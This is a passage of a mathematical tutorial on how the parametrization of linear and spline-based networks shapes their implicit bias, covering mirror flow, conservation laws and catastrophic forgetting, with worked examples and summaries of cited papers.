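By the chain rule, this is the same as db/dt = −(∇²R(b))⁻¹·∇L(b), where ∇²R is the matrix of second derivatives of R. Coefficients move slowly where R curves sharply and quickly where it is nearly flat. With R(b) = ½|b|², the matrix is the identity and we get ordinary gradient flow.

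We can find the potential for the diagonal network in four steps.

1. From the rates of u_i and v_i, each coefficient moves at −4(u_i² + v_i²) times the slope of the loss with respect to b_i.
2. The product u_i·v_i stays at its starting value α², since one factor grows exactly as the other shrinks. Because (u_i² + v_i²)² = (u_i² − v_i²)² + 4u_i²v_i², the speed factor is 4√(b_i² + 4α⁴), which depends only on b_i.
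3. The second derivative of R must be the inverse of this factor, 1/(4√(b_i² + 4α⁴)). Integrating once gives the slope ¼·arcsinh(b_i/2α²), where arcsinh is the inverse of sinh.
4. Integrating again gives

R(b) = ¼ Σ_i [ b_i·arcsinh(b_i/2α²) − √(b_i² + 4α⁴) + 2α² ].

This function is the *hyperbolic entropy*. When the coefficients are much smaller than α², R is close to Σ b_i²/(16α²), which ranks solutions by Euclidean norm. When the coefficients are much larger than α², R is close to ¼ Σ |b_i|·(ln(|b_i|/α²) − 1). As α shrinks, the term ln(1/α²) dominates, so the ranking approaches that of the L1 norm.

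Training from b = 0 ends at the fitting solution with the smallest R, for much the same reason as in the line example. The slope ∇R starts at zero and changes only by combinations of the training inputs, so it ends as such a combination. Because R is convex, this is the condition for minimizing R among all exact fits. In general, this solution is not the one whose u and v are nearest to the start. Woodworth and colleagues derived the function that choosing the nearest u and v would minimize, and it agrees with R only in the two limits.

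For a nonzero start b⁰, the endpoint minimizes the *Bregman divergence* from b⁰,

D_R(b, b⁰) = R(b) − R(b⁰) − ∇R(b⁰)·(b − b⁰).

This is the gap at b between R and its tangent at b⁰. For R = ½|b|² it is half the squared distance between b and b⁰, but in general it is not symmetric.

### Starting from what an earlier task left behind

The divergence gives a simple model of fine-tuning, in which a network starts a new task with the weights from an old one. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) keep the pretrained coefficients fixed and let the imbalance between the two layers shrink to zero. In this limit, a coefficient that was zero after pretraining incurs the usual L1 penalty, while one that was nonzero incurs no penalty as long as it keeps its sign. The size of the pretrained coefficient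 doesn't affect the penalty.

If pretraining left the coefficients at (0.1, 0), this rule lets the first one grow, so fine-tuning on b1 + 2b2 = 2 ends at (2, 0) and predicts 2 on the input (1, 0). Without pretraining, training from a tiny start gave a prediction of 0. The two runs begin with slightly different functions, but their final predictions differ by twenty times the inherited coefficient. For noiseless data in which s features matter and pretraining has correctly identified all but m of them, with the right signs and no false ones, Declèves and colleagues show that about s + m·log d examples suffice. With noisy data, they also need to stop training before the model fits the noise.

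A hidden layer can carry information from one task to the next even when the network's function is reset. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) reset the function to zero between tasks but keep the learned hidden weights. For a given overall weight size, the initial relative scale of the layers does not affect which solution pretraining finds. But it changes the hidden weights that pretraining leaves behind, and so affects which solution fine-tuning finds, which a test on the first task alone would not reveal.

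### When the order of pushes doesn't matter

The diagonal network is easy to analyze because each coefficient has its own parameters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, identify a more general condition. Let G be the map from parameters to coefficients. For each coefficient, consider a push that moves the parameters along the direction in which that coefficient changes fastest. The parametrization is *commuting* if pushing coefficient i for some time and then coefficient j always leads to the same parameter setting as the same two pushes in the opposite order. In terms of derivatives, this means

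∇²G_j·∇G_i − ∇²G_i·∇G_j = 0 for every pair i and j.

In the diagonal network, a push on b1 changes only u1 and v1, so it cannot interfere with a push on b2. Pushes do interfere when two parameters p and q give the coefficients p² and pq. A push on p² rescales p and leaves q alone, while a push on pq mixes the two. Starting from (p, q) = (1, 0), doubling p and then mixing for a time t gives (2·cosh t, 2·sinh t), whereas mixing first and then doubling p gives (2·cosh t, sinh t).

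The main theorem covers commuting parametrizations that are also *regular*, which means that every small change in the coefficients can come from some small change in the parameters. It also requires a technical condition on how far the pushes can continue. Under these conditions, when the parameters follow gradient flow, the coefficients always follow a mirror flow. Its potential R depends only on G and the starting parameters, not on the loss.

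The proof uses the fact that, if the order of the pushes doesn't matter, the current parameters depend only on the total push each coefficient has received. The coefficients are then the slope of a convex function of these totals. R is the convex conjugate of that function, so the slope of R converts coefficients back into total pushes.

The theorem allows the loss to switch during training, so it covers tasks learned in sequence, with the same R for each. If task B is a linear regression problem that the model fits perfectly, training on B ends at the solution for B with the smallest divergence from the point where training on task A ended. R and the two data sets then determine how the model's answers on A change.

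Li and colleagues also prove, as a partial converse, that a smooth parametrization that always produces mirror flows must satisfy a condition slightly weaker than commuting. This rules out a mirror-flow description for products of matrices in general. All the examples they knew of before their paper were *separable*, meaning that some choice of axes gives each coefficient its own parameters, as in the diagonal network.

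They also prove the converse, that every mirror flow with a smooth potential is the gradient flow of some parametrization. The potential defines how lengths are measured in the space of coefficients, and that space may be curved. Nash's embedding theorem guarantees that any such space fits into an ordinary Euclidean space of enough dimensions without changing the length of any path. Coordinates in the larger space serve as the new parameters, and plain gradient flow there reproduces the mirror flow. The result is hard to use in practice because Nash's construction is not explicit. The resulting parametrization is also guaranteed to commute only on the set that training can reach.

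### Mirror flow on a variable clock

A two-layer linear network with one output and full connections between its layers writes the coefficient vector as b = Ww, a matrix times a vector. It represents the same linear functions as the diagonal network. If the layers start balanced, with WᵀW = wwᵀ, the coefficients obey

db/dt = −(|b|·I + bbᵀ/|b|)·∇L(b),

where I is the identity matrix. The model responds twice as strongly along the current direction of b as across it, and all its responses grow with |b|. No potential R produces this matrix, so the dynamics are not an ordinary mirror flow.

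*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* found a way round the problem. With F(b) = (2/3)|b|^(3/2), the equation becomes

∇²F(b)·db/dt = −|b|^(1/2)·∇L(b).

The extra factor |b|^(1/2) is positive, so it changes the speed along the path but not the path itself. This is a *time-warped mirror flow*, a mirror flow in which time is rescaled by a factor that depends on the current position.

The 2021 analysis covered only squared loss and assumed that training converges to a perfect fit. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Optimization by Reparametrization*. Their proof covers any differentiable convex loss that has a minimum and whose gradient satisfies a mild smoothness condition. For such a loss, a unique path exists for all time and converges to a minimizer, and the excess loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by time. They also allow the potential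 to lack second derivatives at one point, which is necessary here because F has none at b = 0, where the clock also stops.

The result still requires the layers to start balanced and the initial loss to be lower than the loss at b = 0, so training cannot start from the zero function. For a general convex loss, the formula for the chosen minimizer also includes an integral along the whole training path, which makes the minimizer hard to predict. Training is again guaranteed to find the minimizer with the smallest divergence from the starting point if the loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training data and the minimizers are exactly the coefficients that produce one particular set of outputs.

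We can apply that rule to the earlier equation, b1 + 2b2 = 2. Starting from (0.1, 0), training the coefficients directly ends at (0.48, 0.76), while the matrix-times-vector network ends at about (0.645, 0.678). As the start shrinks towards zero, both endpoints approach (0.4, 0.8), but the network's does so more slowly, and from (0.1, 0) it is still about three times as far away. The diagonal network approaches (0, 1) instead. The two linear networks have the same depth, the same model class and nearly the same starting function, but their predictions on the input (1, 0) approach 0.4 and 0 because their weights combine into coefficients differently.

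Different parametrizations can also lead to the same solution. Vega and colleagues study *weight normalization*, which uses separate parameters for the length and direction of the coefficient vector. When the length is the exponential of a parameter, a particular choice of constants gives the same potential F as the matrix-times-vector network. In the linear regression example, both parametrizations then reach the same solution from the same starting coefficients, but at different speeds.

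### Where the theory stops

Real training takes finite steps, usually on random batches of data. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut show that gradient descent on a diagonal network of any depth is mirror descent with a small error added at each step. With squared loss and small enough steps, training still converges, and it ends where the theory predicts it would from a slightly different starting point. This shift in the starting point is at most proportional to the largest step. They also extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent. An earlier bound for deep networks required exponentially small steps, so the new result is much closer to practice, at least for these models.

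The choice of loss can matter more. When some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, classification losses such as cross-entropy have no minimum at finite weights, because scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that training for long enough then leads to the rich solution, even from arbitrarily large initial weights. Whether such a model looks lazy or rich therefore depends on both α and when training stops. The optimizer matters too. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) notes that no similar description of the endpoint is available for sign descent, a simplified stand-in for the Adam optimizer.

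The theory's greatest restriction is that it covers only models that are linear in their inputs. A potential can be written in terms of these models' coefficients, but a general nonlinear network has no natural set of coefficients to use. For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from experiments, which mainly test the transition between lazy and rich training.

In the closest test to the line example, Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one input and 10,000 hidden units to pass through a few points. The network computed the zero function at the start of training for every α. When the initial weights were small, it joined the points with straight segments, whatever the relative scale of its two layers. When they were large, it fitted smooth curves resembling cubic splines, and their shape changed with the relative scale. The linear theory would suggest this dependence on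 the starting weights.

They also trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on the MNIST handwritten digits, multiplying the standard starting weights by α. Every run classified all the training images correctly. The error on new images was about 1.4 per cent for α up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave an error of 2.7 per cent, so the networks with large starting weights were barely better than a model with fixed random features. A deeper convolutional network behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In both cases the standard starting scale was close to the edge of the lazy regime.

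The MNIST runs used a separately tuned learning rate for each α, so a difference in speed alone is unlikely to explain the results. But multiplying the weights apparently also changed each network's starting function, which makes these runs less clean than the one-input test. Anguita and colleagues report that the initialization settings in their theory also affect generalization after fine-tuning in convolutional networks for images and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. All these experiments support the account of lazy and rich training in nonlinear networks, but they vary the starting weights within one parametrization rather than comparing two parametrizations of the same nonlinear model class, as the line example does for linear functions.

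## One matrix or a product of matrices

The experiments on nonlinear networks varied the starting weights and kept the parametrization fixed. With linear maps we can do the reverse. Let W be a matrix with n rows and m columns that maps an input x to an output Wx. We can train the entries of W directly, or write W = W2W1 and train the two factors. W1 has r rows, one for each hidden unit, and W2 has r columns.

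The product can equal any n-by-m matrix as long as r is at least the smaller of n and m. With fewer hidden units, it can equal only matrices of rank r or less, so the model class is smaller. A network of this kind, with any number of layers, is called a *deep linear network*.

### How the product moves

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Under gradient flow, a single matrix W follows dW/dt = −G. Deriving the corresponding equation for the factored form takes three steps.

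1. By the chain rule, dW2/dt = −G·W1ᵀ and dW1/dt = −W2ᵀ·G.
2. By the product rule, dW/dt = (dW2/dt)·W1 + W2·(dW1/dt).
3. Substituting gives dW/dt = −(G·W1ᵀW1 + W2W2ᵀ·G).

The same error therefore moves W further along directions in which the layers are already large.

The two layers cannot grow independently. From step 1, W2ᵀW2 and W1W1ᵀ change at exactly the same rate, −(W2ᵀGW1ᵀ + W1GᵀW2). Their difference,

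B = W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ,

keeps its starting value for the whole run. This is a *conservation law*, and it holds for any data and any smooth loss that depends only on W. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, trace such laws to 2014 work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks.

The law comes from redundancy in the parameters. If we double W1 and halve W2, the product stays the same, so the loss has no slope in that direction and gradient flow never moves along it. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) derives a family of conservation laws from this observation.

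The layers are *balanced* when B = 0. In that case WWᵀ = W2·W1W1ᵀ·W2ᵀ = (W2W2ᵀ)², so W2W2ᵀ is the square root of WWᵀ. In the same way, W1ᵀW1 is the square root of WᵀW, and the flow becomes

dW/dt = −(√(WWᵀ)·G + G·√(WᵀW)).

The equation no longer contains the hidden layers, but W still changes differently from a single matrix trained directly, because the size of each step now depends on W.

### Strong directions first

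Suppose the right answer is a matrix W*, and the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. With squared error, G is then W − W*. We can split W* into pairs of an input pattern and an output pattern, each with a strength s (its singular value). If W starts with the same patterns at a small strength w, each strength changes without affecting the others:

- With one matrix, dw/dt = s − w.
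- With a balanced product, dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

One matrix learns all the patterns at the same relative pace. Starting from nearly zero, every strength is about half learned at time 0.69, whether s is 4 or 1. In the product, the factor w slows the growth of any strength that is still small. Each strength grows exponentially at a rate close to 2s, then levels off near s. Starting from w = 0.001, the pattern with s = 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and the pattern with s = 1 at time 3.45. When the pattern with s = 4 is 99 per cent learned, the pattern with s = 1 has reached about 2 per cent of its target.

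This is *staged learning*: long plateaus with quick rises between them. If we stop training early, the product has learned the strongest patterns almost completely and the rest hardly at all, while a single matrix has learned a faded copy of everything. The two models then give different answers even though both were on course for W*. (If the inputs vary more in some directions than others, a single matrix also learns some patterns faster, but the order depends on the inputs and not on how strong each pattern is in W*.)

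Learning in stages also requires a suitable initialization. *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) gives the flow when B is λ times the identity matrix. For aligned patterns, the speed is then √(λ² + 4w²) instead of 2w. When λ is much larger than the strengths, this speed is nearly constant, and the product behaves like a single matrix with a higher learning rate. The plateaus disappear in this case, which is again the lazy limit.

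The same formula explains why learning can fail when a later task reverses an earlier one. Suppose a balanced product has learned w = 1 and the new target is −1. To get there, w has to pass through zero, where its speed is also zero, so it approaches zero and stops. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) finds that such reversals fail in theory from balanced starts and succeed whenever λ is nonzero. In practice, rounding errors may push the balanced network past zero, but only very slowly, whereas a single matrix goes straight through.

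### One output changes and another follows

The smallest product of matrices that can show forgetting has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Its outputs for the two inputs are v·u1 and v·u2, where the weight v is used for both inputs and u1 and u2 are each used for only one. These outputs can be any pair of numbers, just as they can with a single matrix (w1, w2).

Suppose both outputs start at 1, and we then train only the second, toward a target of ¼. With one matrix, training changes only w2, so the first output stays at 1. The calculation for the product follows.

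1. Let e be the target minus the second output. Then v changes at the rate e·u2, u2 at the rate e·v, and u1 not at all.
2. Both v² and u2² change at the rate 2e·v·u2, so c = v² − u2² stays constant. Since u1 is fixed, this agrees with the general law.
3. At the end v·u2 = ¼, so u2 = 1/(4v). Substituting this into c gives v² − 1/(16v²) = c.
4. Solving for v² gives v² = ½(c + √(c² + ¼)). The first output ends at this v times the unchanged u1.

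| Start | c | K(1,2)/K(2,2) at the start | Final v | Final first output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix, w1 = w2 = 1 | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| v = 10, u1 = u2 = 0.1 | 99.99 | 0.0001 | 9.9995 | about 0.99995 |
| v = u1 = u2 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v = 0.1, u1 = u2 = 10 | −99.99 | 0.9999 | 0.0250 | about 0.25 |

Training changes the smaller weight more, because the output has a larger slope with respect to it. When v is 10, a small change in the private weight u2 is enough, and the first output stays almost the same. When v is 0.1, the shared weight falls to a quarter of its value, which lowers both outputs.

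The runs in the two extreme rows learn the new task at the same speed, so learning speed cannot explain the difference in forgetting. K(2,2) = v² + u2² equals √(c² + 4f²), where f is the second output, and c has the same magnitude in both rows. The second output therefore follows exactly the same curve over time in both runs, but the loss on the first input ends up hundreds of millions of times larger in one than in the other.

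If the kernel kept its starting value, the first output in the middle row would move half as far as the second and end at 0.625. It ends at 0.5 instead because the kernel changes as v and u2 shrink. Along this path, the first output is always the square root of the second.

Freezing v would turn the product back into a single matrix with a rescaled learning rate, and the first output would stay at 1. Chu and colleagues point out the same remedy for the redundant shared matrix in their expert layer.

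### The two-model forgetting theorem

*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version. It compares f(x) = w·x with f(x) = vᵀUx, where U has h rows, on two tasks with perpendicular inputs. Both models first fit task 1 exactly, then train on task 2.

1. Every step moves w by a combination of task 2's inputs. These are perpendicular to task 1's inputs, so the answers on task 1 don't change. The single-layer model forgets exactly nothing.
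2. In the two-layer model, the rows of U also move only along task 2's inputs. The hidden activations on task 1 therefore stay as they were.
3. But v moves too, and task 1's answers depend on it. If task 1 has n examples, stacked as the rows of X1, its loss rises from zero to |X1·U0ᵀ(v_T − v_0)|²/(2n), where U0 and v_0 are the weights before task 2 and v_T is the output layer after it.

The one-unit example is the smallest case. Starting from v = u1 = u2 = 1, the formula gives a loss of ½·(½)² = ⅛ on the first input. The argument holds for gradient descent with any step size, so it does not require gradient flow.

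Both models represent the same functions, since setting v = (1, 0, …, 0) and making w the first row of U reproduces any w. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a nonlinearity, which is a sufficient reason here only because there is a single output. With several outputs and a narrow hidden layer, the two-layer class would be smaller. The theorem also allows the two starting functions to differ outside task 1, but this doesn't undermine the comparison, because the single-layer model forgets nothing from any starting point.

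Forgetting in the two-layer model can be zero. The proof guarantees a positive amount only if h is at most n, the matrix X1·U0ᵀ has rank h, and v changes. The paper adds that forgetting could be more severe with a small hidden layer. The proof shows that a small layer makes some forgetting certain when the other conditions hold, but it doesn't compare the amounts at different widths. The paper makes that comparison by experiment in nonlinear networks.

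Perpendicular inputs are also the best possible case for a single matrix, because its kernel for two inputs a and b is a·b, which is then zero. The two-layer kernel is |v|²(a·b) + (Ua)·(Ub), and the extra term can be negative. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), with one hidden unit, v = 1 and U = (1, −2), so the outputs on a and b are 1 and −1. The kernel entry for the pair is 1 for the single matrix and 1 − 1 = 0 for the product. Training the output on b from −1 to −½ raises the output on a from 1 to 1.25 with the single matrix, but changes it only to about 0.99 with the product. So factoring a matrix can reduce forgetting as well as cause it, depending on how the hidden layer represents the two inputs.

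### When the hidden weights drop out of the equation

For the balanced product, we could write the path of W without mentioning the factors. It would be useful to know when this is possible in general, because then the current function and a few constants set at initialization would determine everything later training does.

Marcotte and colleagues pose the question using the equation dz/dt = −M·∇f(z), where z lists the entries of W, f is the loss as a function of z, and M is JJᵀ computed for the entries of W instead of the network's outputs. M normally depends on the hidden parameters. The path is *intrinsic* if, from a given start, a single function of z alone gives M throughout training for every smooth loss. This condition is weaker than being a mirror flow, because M need not come from a potential.

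The one-unit network passes this test. M is v²I + uuᵀ, where u lists u1 and u2. Because z = vu, uuᵀ equals zzᵀ/v². The conservation law for the whole network keeps λ = v² − |u|² fixed, which gives v² = ½(λ + √(λ² + 4|z|²)). M therefore depends only on z and λ, so apart from the initial value of z, the initial weights affect the later path of z only through λ.

In wider networks, the product W and the conserved quantities can leave more of the weights undetermined. Two 2-by-2 factors contain eight numbers. Nguyen and Montúfar show that this network has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. W fixes four of the eight numbers and the conservation laws fix three, which leaves one undetermined. If B is a multiple of the identity, the remaining number only rotates the hidden units among themselves. This rotation changes neither W2W2ᵀ nor W1ᵀW1, so it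 doesn't affect how W moves. For any other B, the remaining number does affect these two matrices.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that the path is intrinsic when B is a multiple of the identity and both factors have full rank r, with r no larger than either n or m. For full-rank factors with r up to the larger of n and m, they prove that no other start makes the path intrinsic for every loss. This second proof requires including losses that use different formulas in different regions of W. They also give a similar sufficient condition for deeper networks with square layers.

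Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, considers only smooth losses and hidden layers wider than both the input and the output. When both factors have full rank, the path is intrinsic for exactly two special families of initial weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution fall into these families with probability zero, unless the network has just one input and one output. If the example above had three or more hidden units and weights drawn this way, its path would almost certainly no longer be intrinsic.

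In such a network, two different training histories from the same start can arrive at the same W with different hidden weights. The next task may then move W in different ways and damage old answers by different amounts, even though the two networks computed the same function before that task. But the hidden information is limited. Tao notes that the flow closes again if we track W2W2ᵀ and W1ᵀW1 alongside W, and the negative result does not rule out good approximations or simpler descriptions of a particular loss.

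For ReLU networks, Marcotte and colleagues use a longer description, built from the products of weights along each path through the network. If no weight is zero at initialization, this description and the conserved quantities together locally determine all the weights. But the description records each path through the hidden units separately, so it contains more information than the function's outputs.

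### How training wears away the starting point

Conservation laws are exact only for gradient flow. In the one-unit example, a real step of size η changes v to v + ηe·u2 and u2 to u2 + ηe·v. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (v² − u2²) = old (v² − u2²) · (1 − η²e²).

As Yang and Ziyin note for gradient descent in general, each step is perpendicular to the direction of the symmetry. But the path is curved, so a straight step lands slightly off it. Each step therefore shrinks the imbalance by an amount proportional to η², and only when there is an error. Starting from v = 10 with a learning rate of 0.005, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.002 per cent over the whole run, so the answers in the table hardly change.

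If examples disagree, this noise keeps the error e from settling at zero on every batch, so the factor 1 − η²e² continues to shrink the imbalance long after the average loss has levelled off. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that, for the loss (uwx − y)², stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves to u² = w², while gradient flow preserves the initial difference between u² and w². Adding independent random noise to the weights doesn't have this effect, because it also pushes them along the symmetry direction, and they drift without limit.

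*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the idea to a broad class of continuous symmetries and concludes that SGD ends at solutions independent of the initialization. However, it proves attraction only along directions in which the loss is constant, so two runs could still learn different functions for other reasons.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, reduces the imbalance faster. If the decay rate is μ, the imbalance falls as exp(−2μt), whether or not there is any error. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the slope for each weight separately, so they don't conserve the imbalance even with tiny steps. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves v and u2 by equal amounts and preserves v − u2 instead. Starting from v = 10 and u1 = u2 = 0.1, the first output ends at about 0.9925 under sign descent, which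 is a small drop but roughly 160 times the drop under gradient flow.

*Neural Mechanics* (2020) derived equations for how the once-conserved quantities change under weight decay, momentum, noise and finite steps. The equations' predictions matched measurements almost perfectly on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the Tiny ImageNet photographs.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's initialization still affects it after training. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales of initial weights and recorded the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across those scales.

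| Training method | Gap in points, batches of 16 | Gap in points, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With batches of 128, SGD at the lowest learning rate fitted over 99.5 per cent of the training images at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent down to 58.6. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. A standard recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy.

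Das and colleagues organize these results by three sums over the training steps: η² divided by the batch size for SGD noise, η times the decay strength for weight decay, and η alone for adaptive optimizers, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, the sum for SGD is tiny, which explains why thousands of extra epochs have so little effect. They prove the scaling for linear networks but propose it only as a way to organize the results for convolutional ones.

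The comparison between optimizers needs care because, as the paper acknowledges, a learning rate of 0.001 is normal for Adam but very low for SGD. The networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside them, so larger initial weights barely change the function but make each SGD step smaller relative to the weights. Part of the gap may therefore reflect slow learning rather than a conserved imbalance. The experiment also varies only the overall scale of the weights and tests a single task, so it doesn't measure forgetting of earlier tasks.

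### Forgetting from a balanced start

One matrix and a product of two can forget differently even after weight decay has removed the influence of the starting point. Suppose we train the one-unit network to output 1 on both inputs with a little weight decay. Any of the three starts in the table drifts towards v² = u1² + u2², with v ≈ 1.19 and u1 = u2 ≈ 0.84. If we then switch the decay off and train the second output to ¼, the first output ends at about 0.75, whereas a single matrix would leave it at 1. Since the initialization no longer matters, this forgetting comes from the product form together with the balance that weight decay produces.

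In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze this situation for linear networks of any depth. They assume that the network has reached a minimum of the old task's loss with weight decay, and that the new task's inputs are a random rotation of the old ones. They measure how closely the first update on the new task aligns with the directions in which the old loss curves most sharply, on a scale where a random update scores 1.

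For square layers with d inputs, their approximate lower bound on this score is ½ with one layer and d/k with two, where k is the effective rank of the old task, roughly the number of patterns that matter in it. With two layers, 100 inputs and an effective rank of 5, the bound is 20. The low rank makes the alignment possible. After the old task, the layers pass signals mainly along a few strong patterns, and the new task's gradient has to travel through the same layers. Additional layers concentrate the gradient further.

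Peng and colleagues also found the alignment in nonlinear networks. Nearly 10 per cent of the new update lay along the sharpest 0.06 per cent of directions, and the alignment persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. In their approximation, forgetting is half the product of the alignment score, the squared length of the update and the average curvature of the old loss. Depth can change all three, so the jump in alignment from one layer to two establishes a mechanism for forgetting but is not enough to predict how much more the deeper network will forget.

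## Local and global coordinates for the same curves

The deep linear networks above forget because old and new tasks use the same weights. An obvious remedy is to give each region of the input its own parameters. Curves made of straight segments show the benefits and drawbacks of doing this while keeping the model class exactly the same.

### Hats and ramps

This section uses continuous curves on the interval from 0 to 3 that are straight between whole numbers. They can bend only at 1 and 2, but we also count the two ends as corners, so the corners are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

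*Hat coordinates* have one parameter per corner, h0 to h3. Each parameter multiplies a hat function, which is 1 at its own corner, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring corners and stays at 0 beyond them. So each parameter is the height of the curve at its corner.

*Ramp coordinates* use a constant and three ramps:

f(x) = c + r0·max(0, x) + r1·max(0, x − 1) + r2·max(0, x − 2).

Each ramp is a ReLU unit with a fixed starting point. The parameter c is the height at 0, r0 is the first slope, and r1 and r2 are the changes of slope at 1 and 2.

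We can convert hats to ramps with c = h0, r0 = h1 − h0, r1 = h2 − 2h1 + h0 and r2 = h3 − 2h2 + h1. In the other direction, h0 = c, h1 = c + r0, h2 = c + 2r0 + r1 and h3 = c + 3r0 + 2r1 + r2. Any four heights correspond to exactly one setting of the ramps, so both systems give the same curves. *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (Southworth, Actor and colleagues, 2026) also gives the conversion for smoother curves built from polynomial pieces and powers of ramps.

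Suppose we train only on x = 1 until the height there has risen by 1. The output is linear in the parameters in both systems, so K stays fixed, and the height at another corner b changes by K(1,b)/K(1,1).

1. With hats, K(a,b) is the sum of the products of each hat's heights at a and b. No hat is above zero at two different corners, so K(1,b) = 0 for every other corner, and nothing else moves. These are the table coordinates of the two-number example, with four entries.
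2. With ramps, K(a,b) = 1 + Σ max(0, a − t)·max(0, b − t), where t runs over the starting points 0, 1 and 2. The 1 comes from the constant.
3. At a = 1, the ramps that start at 1 and 2 are still zero. So K(1,b) = 1 + b, which is 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four corners.
4. Dividing by K(1,1) = 2 gives changes of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Corner raised by 1 | Changes at 0, 1, 2, 3 with hats | Changes at 0, 1, 2, 3 with ramps |
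|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.17, 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.6, 1 |

With ramps, correcting the height at 1 moves the height at 3 twice as much as the height at 1. If the ramps instead rose to the left from starting points at 3, 2 and 1, the available curves would be the same, but correcting the height at 1 would move the height at 0 by 1.5 times as much as the height at 1, and the height at 3 by only 0.17 times as much.

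The ramp model can represent a lone peak at 1, with c = 0, r0 = 1, r1 = −2 and r2 = 1. Training on x = 1 alone cannot produce this peak, because r1 and r2 get no gradient there. Training on all four corners together can, but slowly. The ramp model learns fastest a pattern of heights that have the same sign everywhere and rise steadily. It learns slowest a pattern that alternates in sign, which takes about 240 times as long. With hats, all patterns at the corners take equally long to learn.

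The gap widens quickly on finer grids. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that for n ramps and evenly spread data, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates grows as n⁴, while for hats it stays bounded. With ramps, training therefore fits the smooth part of a curve first and the wiggles much later.

### What locality costs

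Suppose the target curve is f(x) = x, and both models start at zero and train only on the corners 0 and 1. The ramp model reaches c = 0 and r0 = 1, so it correctly predicts 2 and 3 at the other corners. The hat model still predicts 0 at both, because the zeros in K that keep new training from changing old answers also prevent this generalization.

Hats do generalize a little between corners. Training at 1.5 moves h1 and h2 equally, so raising the height there by 1 raises both neighbouring corners by 1 and the height at 2.5 by 0.5. A finer grid shortens this reach but adds parameters, each of which needs its own data.

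The number of grid corners grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with four corners along each axis has 4² = 16 corners for two inputs and 4¹⁰, or about a million, for ten. Most of those million corners will never have a training example nearby.

A design that needs fewer hats adds up one curve per input, such as g1(x1) + g2(x2). Ten inputs then need only 40 hats, but the model can represent fewer functions, and training at one point now affects distant points. It cannot represent the product x1·x2, for example. Training it at (1, 0) moves the output at (1, 3) half as far as the output at (1, 0), because the two points share the hat for x1 = 1 (K is 1 between them and 2 for the trained point with itself). In general, two grid points interfere in proportion to the share of coordinates they have in common. If two points each have 20 coordinates, and each coordinate falls at random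 on one of four corners, the chance that the points have none in common is about 0.3 per cent.

*KASAM* (2022) proposed an additive spline model of this kind with "guaranteed robustness to catastrophic forgetting". The two-input calculation shows that this guarantee cannot mean zero interference.

### One spline and five peaks

In a *Kolmogorov-Arnold network*, or KAN, each connection applies its own learnable curve to a single number, and each unit adds up the results. In an ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), each connection has one weight and each unit applies a fixed activation function. The curves in a KAN are usually *B-splines*, which are sums of local polynomial bumps. Hats are the simplest case of these bumps. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) counts G + k coefficients for a connection with a grid of G cells and polynomial pieces of degree k.

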